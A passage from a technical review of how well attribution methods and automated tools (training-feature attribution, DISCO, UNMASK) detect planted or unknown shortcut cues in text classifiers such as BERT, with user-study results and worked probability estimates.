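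A further reason may be that a feature's score can't show whether a deletion made the feature inactive. For the linear probe, the score is (xⱼ − bⱼ)wⱼ, where xⱼ is the feature's activity in the sentence, bⱼ is its average activity in the background and wⱼ is its weight. If a deletion makes the feature inactive, xⱼ is zero, and the score is the same as in any other sentence where the feature is inactive. Token scores have the same problem with missing words.

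In the insertion test, scores averaged over many sentences did exactly as well as scores for the sentence in question, even though an average gives the same ranking for every text. The 0.792 may therefore show mainly that sentiment clauses activate features that are important in general. The test also differs from finding a planted shortcut, because Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the test sentences and did not train GPT-2 to rely on anything.

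### The full protocol on decoders

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no study that repeated the whole marker-word protocol on a decoder. That protocol tests the full set of attribution methods on each of three cues: a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair. The actor-name study comes closest, but it tested only one type of cue on one old model with three methods.

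The results for BERT may not hold for large language models. Gradient times input may well do better on many decoders than on BERT because their layer normalisation differs. Nobody seems to have checked whether the gradient norm still performs best on decoders.

Word pairs could be harder to interpret in a decoder. In an ordered pair, only the second marker's position can contain information about both markers. If the classifier computes the order there, HTA might assign nearly all the attribution to the second marker, even though the first one determines the label.

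Recent comparisons on larger decoders mostly use deletion tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with LIME, gradient times input and others on six models, but with only seven prompts and no planted cue. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* includes tests on models as large as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Deletion tests can run on any open model without retraining, which probably explains their popularity, but they provide no known correct attribution to compare the results with.

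*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another problem, which affects tests where a token's attribution score determines how much of the token is kept. A method may get a better result on these tests only because the way it distributes its scores leaves more information in the altered text.

### When the output is text

When a model writes an answer with the tokens y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

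p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A large language model feeds each token it generates back in as input, so explaining "the output" can mean attributing one token to all the text before it, one token to the prompt alone, or the whole answer to the prompt.

Nguyen illustrates the difference with the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. The word "black" gets the most credit when only the prompt is eligible. Both results are correct answers to different questions.

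A language model's own earlier tokens can receive enough attribution to make the results misleading. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total attribution, the question 25 per cent, the system prompt 10 per cent and formatting tokens the remaining 36 per cent. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed so that they could receive no attribution, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the original, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

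Explaining a single word of a model's answer could easily miss a planted shortcut. Suppose a model has learned to rate any film with a certain actor as negative and writes, "Negative. The plot drags and the acting is wooden." The actor's name may determine the first word, which then makes the complaints likely. An explanation of "wooden" could therefore give most of the credit to "Negative" and very little to the name. To find the shortcut, the developer would have to explain the first word separately or score the prompt against the whole answer.

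*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) handles these chains by tracing influence back through the generated text to the prompt. On two eight-billion-parameter models, this method outperformed direct scoring of each output step in all 40 deletion tests, by 11 per cent on average. The tests removed whole sentences from the prompt, so they provide little evidence about whether the method could pick out a single name.

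The choice of score matters more for a language model than for a two-label classifier, because a language model's probability for one token depends on its scores for every other token in the vocabulary. In Nguyen's experiment, rankings based on a token's raw score and rankings based on its log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57.

Deletion tests also become harder to interpret. The model may write much the same answer from memory after a tester removes the sentences it supposedly depended on, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes of its tests on biographies, so a small change in the answer doesn't prove that those sentences had no influence. Nguyen recommends keeping the original answer and measuring how its probability changes when parts of the prompt are removed, because a newly generated answer responds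 to a different question.

Planting a cue would avoid the problem of memory because a model cannot have learned an arbitrary link between an invented word and an answer beforehand. Mateos Salles and colleagues studied only classification because spurious tokens are hard to separate from meaningful ones when any word in the vocabulary can be the output. They encourage others to build similar tests for generated text. A simple test could plant a cue that changes one fixed word of the answer, leaving a clear target while the model writes the rest freely.

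## Finding a cue that nobody has named

Researchers who plant a cue know what to look for, and they usually examine texts that contain it. A developer searching for an unknown shortcut has neither advantage. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed how much this matters in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. They created a shortcut by removing every negative sentence that contained the word "movie" from the SST film reviews, then trained BERT on the rest.

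The remaining sentences are all genuine and correctly labelled, so someone reading a few of them would not notice anything odd. Inserted words are easier to spot. An earlier dataset had the word "text" added to positive sentences, producing lines like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level".

BERT learned the shortcut, and its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5 per cent, no better than guessing. Integrated gradients made the shortcut easy to see in sentences such as "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". But fewer than 3.3 per cent of the sentences contain the word, and explanations of the others do not reveal the shortcut.

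### The chance of seeing the cue

If a share c of the texts contain a cue, a developer who reads explanations of n randomly chosen texts will see it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With c at 3.3 per cent, the upper limit for "movie", the chances are:

| Explanations read | Cue appears at least once | At least twice | At least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 81% | 49% | 23% |
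| 100 | 97% | 85% | 65% |

Seeing a cue highlighted once is unlikely to be enough to identify it. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, people who say that a model relies on a spurious cue mean that it does so in general, but an explanation covers only one text. A developer could easily mistake a single high score for "movie" for a quirk of that sentence. A developer who needs three examples to become suspicious would miss the cue about three times in four after reading 50 explanations, even if the attribution method never made a mistake.

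The shortcut is also hard to detect from overall accuracy. Suppose the classifier gets 93 per cent of the other sentences right and 3.3 per cent of the test sentences contain "movie". The shortcut then lowers accuracy by 0.033 × (93 − 47.5), or 1.5 points. If the test data came from the same source as the altered training data, accuracy wouldn't fall at all, because every "movie" sentence there would be positive.

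Reading explanations of the classifier's mistakes improves the odds a good deal. Under the same assumptions, about a fifth of the mistakes involve "movie", so ten randomly chosen mistakes would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that does. However, this works only if the test set has negative reviews containing the word, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut can't ensure that.

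Idahl and colleagues criticize most evaluations for ignoring this problem. Either every text in the evaluation contains the cue, or the researchers show people only the texts that do. Results from such studies are an upper limit on what explanations would achieve in practice.

### Highlighting words in the training data

Ordinary attribution methods can highlight words only in the text they are explaining, but the classifier learned its shortcut from the training data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to address this by highlighting words in the training data.

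Their method builds on instance attribution, which looks for the training examples that most influenced a prediction. In its classic form, it estimates how the loss (a measure of error) on a test text t would change if training example i counted slightly more:

I(t, i) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result is a list of training texts, and the developer has to work out what they have in common.

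Training-feature attribution takes the gradient of the influence score I with respect to the token embeddings of a training text to show which words made that text influential. In one illustration, a classifier wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. An influential training example is "shut up!", and the method highlights its exclamation mark.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also combined these highlights across many training examples. One version takes the top word from each of the most and least influential examples and counts how often each word appears. Another fits a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart by their words, and selects the words with the largest weights. Exact influence scores take a lot of computation for BERT, so they used a faster approximation based on its last layer, or measured how similar the network's representations of two texts were.

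They tested these methods on two known shortcuts that nobody had planted. In IMDB reviews, the shortcut was a numerical rating such as "8/10". To confirm that BERT used the ratings, they first replaced each one with the opposite extreme, which flipped 38 per cent of predictions. They counted a method as successful on a review if the five words it ranked highest included a number from 1 to 10.

The other shortcut was lexical overlap in natural language inference. Classifiers tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, as in "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". Highlights on such a test example can't reveal the pattern, because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In ordinary training examples only some of the words overlap, so a top-scored word that overlaps is some evidence of the shortcut. A method succeeded if the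 top word in a retrieved training example occurred in both sentences.

| Method | Ratings (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradient | 64 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78 | – |
| Influential examples alone | 0 | 32.0 |
| Similar examples + gradient | 84 | 71.6 |
| Similar examples + integrated gradients | 53 | 80.9 |
| Similar examples + logistic regression | 99 | – |
| Influential examples + gradient | 98 | 37.9 |
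| Influential examples + integrated gradients | 78 | 39.5 |
| Influential examples + logistic regression | 48 | – |

The best hybrid found the ratings in 99 per cent of reviews, but a developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know which hybrid to pick. The six hybrids average 77 per cent, about the same as integrated gradients alone. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used influential examples with gradients in most of their later work. That hybrid scored near the top on ratings but poorly on overlap.

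All 100 test reviews contained a rating, and all the inference examples had overlapping words, so the methods were not tested on a cue as rare as "movie". Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a suitable validation set.

The researchers then looked for shortcuts that nobody had reported, starting with tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or harmless. They excluded words on a list of hate-speech terms and added up the remaining scores across misclassified tweets. Ordinary attribution ranked the full stop, "you", "@" and "the" highest, while the hybrid method ranked "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" highest. Masking "white" flipped 33.3 per cent of predictions on tweets that contained it, and masking "you" flipped 13.6 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random word.

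Ordinary attribution and the hybrid did equally well at finding cues that nobody had named. A person still has to judge which tokens on the lists are spurious. "White" and "trash" together form an insult, so a classifier has some reason to react to them, but "@" and the full stop are not evidence of abuse.

On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the influential examples suggested that BERT responded to the form "Is X the same as Y?". Rewording these questions as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but BERT reversed only 23 per cent of its answers.

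### Nine graduate students look for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran a user study, which is the most direct evidence on whether people can find an unknown cue in a text classifier. They planted three kinds of cue in IMDB reviews:

- neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" and "mysterious", inserted into positive reviews
- six common first names, such as Jacob and Emma, which replaced the names in positive reviews
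- pronouns, with male ones kept for positive reviews and female ones for negative reviews.

In the test set the cues no longer predicted the label, so the classifier made mistakes. Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, with a different kind of cue and a different method each time. For each task they saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews and had to name the most likely cues and the label that went with each. They could also type in their own texts and see what the classifier predicted.

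| Explanation | Cues found (%) | Correct label for the cue (%) | Queries to the classifier | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples alone | 3.7 | 100 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 100 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples + gradient | 47.0 | 94.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who had only the influential examples gave up early. IMDB reviews are long, and the display didn't show which part of a retrieved review mattered. The hybrid did best, but its users still missed more than half of the planted words.

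The ranking of the two better methods is uncertain because only nine people used each one, and the random pairing of methods with cue types may have given one method easier tasks. The study also left out the gradient norm, which would have been a stronger competitor than integrated gradients with averaged components.

Finding the cues was also easier than it would be in practice. The students knew there was a cue and that it consisted of specific words. The researchers showed them only mistakes, most of which probably contained a planted word, whereas many randomly selected reviews would not have contained a cue like "movie". The study had no group without explanations, so we don't know how many cues the students would have found just by reading the reviews and querying the classifier.

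### What people do with a correct explanation

Finding the cue is of little use if people don't act on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend each model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

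The researchers had separately checked that attribution maps expose a planted background. They trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and it labelled the empty backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy. The maps correctly put most of the weight on the background.

Median ratings with the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients were 4, 4 and 3 for a clean model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A shortcut usually leaves the predictions looking right, so participants had to rely on the maps, and many were not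 confident enough to do so.

### Unknown cues and false alarms in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds.

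One study tested whether a model used a cue by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class the cue was planted in. A model counted as flawed if more than 85 per cent switched and clean if fewer than 10 per cent did.

With both flawed and clean models, they could measure false alarms, which the marker-word experiments on text had not measured. They put the tag on test images and compared each model's attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity score is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It should be high for the flawed model and low for the clean one.

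| Method | Bone age, flawed model | Bone age, clean model | Dog breeds, flawed model | Dog breeds, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps barely differ between a model that depends on the tag and one that ignores it, and the gradient even highlights the tag slightly more in the clean model. A developer who saw the clean model's map would report a shortcut that doesn't exist. The tag may attract attribution because it has sharp edges, whatever the model has learned. Guided backpropagation was best at showing a real cue but also gave the highest false-alarm scores in the table.

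Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a developer who has only images without the cue. They compared the maps of flawed and clean models on ordinary images, reasoning that similar maps would give no warning. For three of the four methods the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps differed. They still conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown tag. This measure doesn't establish that conclusion, but it is probably right, because a developer has no clean model to compare with, and two networks trained on the same data can also produce different maps.

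Their user study is better evidence. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned a random subset of the participants that a model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median rating on the same five-point scale. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
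|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad lowered its rating by one point, but that means little, because participants who had a warning and no explanation preferred the flawed model to the clean one by the same margin. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. They had a lot of help, because TCAV scores a cue only if someone has already thought to test for it.

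### How far the image results apply to text

Adebayo and colleagues say in the conference version of the paper that it is unclear whether their findings extend to text, but some of the reasons for failure clearly do. A developer whose sample doesn't include the cue will not see it, whether it is a hospital tag or the word "movie". A blurred background resembles a property of a whole text, such as capitalisation or writing style, which has no particular token to highlight.

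The false-alarm rates measured on image networks can't be applied to text classifiers, because text has no counterpart to sharp edges and the image networks were not transformers. There is still reason to expect false alarms from the gradient norm on BERT, since the words it ranked highest overlapped as much between a trained classifier and an untrained one as between two trained ones. Measuring comparable rates for text would require clean classifiers and texts with the cue added, and the marker-word experiments already produced both.

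A false alarm may be easier to rule out in text. Someone who suspects "movie" can add it to a few negative reviews and see within minutes whether the predictions change, and the graduate students could test their own suspicions the same way. As with the planted pairs, though, this test would miss a word that affects predictions only in combination with another word.

### Adding up explanations over a whole dataset

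Software can search all the explanations for rare cues. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that averages the attention a BERT-based classifier gives to each word over an entire dataset, with a penalty for rare words, then does the same on a second dataset for the same task. A large difference between the two results marks a word as suspicious. For example, "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews, while "great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants.

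Genuine words specific to one subject, such as "delicious", also show a large difference. To filter them out, the program replaces each suspicious word with synonyms and checks whether accuracy changes. In one product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

This approach relies on attention weights, which can miss the decisive words, although other attribution methods could replace them. It also needs a second dataset that doesn't share the shortcut. Even after human annotators checked the results, the list for SST2 included "recycled", which is surely a real criticism when a reviewer applies it to a plot.

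Other researchers summarise explanations in different ways. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the sound segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use a language model to list the concepts that recur. *FIND* (2020) has people judge a text classifier's hidden features instead of its individual predictions and switch off the irrelevant ones. This improved the classifiers in its experiments with convolutional networks.

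None of this would be necessary to find the "movie" shortcut. In 10,000 training sentences, up to 330 would contain the word, all labeled positive, so counting how often each word appears with each label would reveal it. But the count wouldn't show whether the classifier uses the word. Two newer tools start from such statistics and then test the classifier itself, without computing attribution scores.

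### DISCO: putting phrases into neutral texts

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, search the training data for phrases that make a classifier predict a particular label. The program works in three steps:

1. Collect every phrase that occurs often enough in the training data.
2. Keep the phrases that are strongly associated with one of the classifier's predictions.
3. Insert each remaining phrase into texts about which the classifier is undecided, and keep it if the average prediction for its label exceeds 0.7.

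The association in step 2 between a phrase s and a prediction y is

log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / (−log P(s, y))

It is 1 if they always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. On SST2, step 2 cut 125 frequent phrases to 67, and step 3 cut those to 17. One surviving rule for BERT was that "in its" predicts positive. On a set of longer film reviews, "because he's" predicted negative.

Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO with planted phrases such as "acceptable retrieval conditional" for one label and "one two three four" for the other. They placed each phrase at the start of 20 or 80 per cent of the training texts, and 60 or 90 per cent of those texts had the matching label. At the higher setting of both figures, DISCO found all the planted phrases on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, and also succeeded on the other datasets except SST2. A strong link between phrase and label helped DISCO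 more than a high phrase frequency did.

DISCO's misses are hard to interpret. It was right to leave out any phrase that a classifier never learned, and the evidence that the classifiers used the phrases is weak. The paper's summary links the MultiRC shortcuts to an 18.8 per cent loss of performance, but its results section describes the effect on test performance as minimal.

The planted phrases were also far more common than "movie". For a word that occurs in 3.3 per cent of texts and always goes with one of two equally common labels, the association score is

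log 2 / (−log 0.033) ≈ 0.2

A perfectly reliable but rare cue therefore gets a low score and could be lost in step 2. On SST2, DISCO also searched only for phrases of two to ten words, so it could have found "movie" only as part of a phrase such as "this movie". The experiments covered only consecutive words, which rules out most planted word pairs.

Step 3 can produce garbled text. One example begins "with rare birds in its with the shipping news before it", and a classifier's response to such text may not reflect how it treats normal sentences. Zhang and colleagues list the narrow choice of contexts among the method's limitations.

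People have to decide which of the program's rules are shortcuts. Four machine-learning developers judged whether each rule was a wrong reason for the prediction. Their agreement was perfect on MultiRC but slightly below chance for the LSTM on SST2, where the rules included very short ones such as "n't" → negative. The study did not test whether the rules helped the developers fix a classifier.

### UNMASK: editing the cue out

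*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to suggest cues from batches of unlabelled training texts. Each suggestion is a surface pattern written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Code can express patterns that a list of phrases can't, such as "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise".

The program discards patterns that don't predict a label reliably on two separate parts of the data. For each remaining pattern, it checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present and the true label is different. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a second language model checks the result. If p is the classifier's probability for the associated label, the effect of the pattern is the average of

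Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

The pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability drops by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

On MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, 625 suggestions were reduced to ten patterns. UNMASK confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten, with the average effect of each on BERT. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label in the data, where 1 means no association.

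| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Δp (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Long hypothesis | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

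The last row doesn't show that a cue can be strong in the data without the classifier using it, although Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence for that claim. The claim may still be true in general. But removing the pattern in the last row affected BERT more than removing the pattern in the row above. The effect was not statistically significant, but the test used only 27 pairs of texts, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size.

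UNMASK did well on a set of website comments labelled for toxicity. Six of its ten patterns contained words for social groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked in the data. When single words were ranked by their association with the labels, the top ten were all insults. One of UNMASK's other patterns, a list of insults such as "idiot", had the largest effect of any pattern. People would disagree about whether such insults are a shortcut or a good reason to label a comment toxic.

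On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts. The ten surviving patterns for IMDB and the ten for SST2 were nearly all words of praise or criticism, and editing them out changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because such words express the sentiment that the task is about. BERT may still use these words, since an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it in some other way.

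An empty result also doesn't mean that the classifier had no shortcuts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had shown that BERT relies on numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. A rating is easy to describe in a line of code, yet none of UNMASK's ten patterns for IMDB involves ratings. Ratings may have been too rare in the sample of 5,000 reviews, or they may have ranked below the sentiment words.

The success on MNLI is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers had written about the dataset's overlap and negation shortcuts for years before GPT-4o's release, so the model may have drawn them from its training data. A shortcut planted for the test, such as the one created by deleting "movie" reviews, would avoid this problem.

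Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge other limits. A pattern has to be expressible as a simple test on the text, which excludes most shortcuts that depend on topic or style. An edit can change more than the pattern, and when several patterns occur in the same text the program removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate what each one contributes. In a human check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. A full run on MNLI cost about ten dollars in language-model fees, so a developer could afford to try the method on most classifiers.
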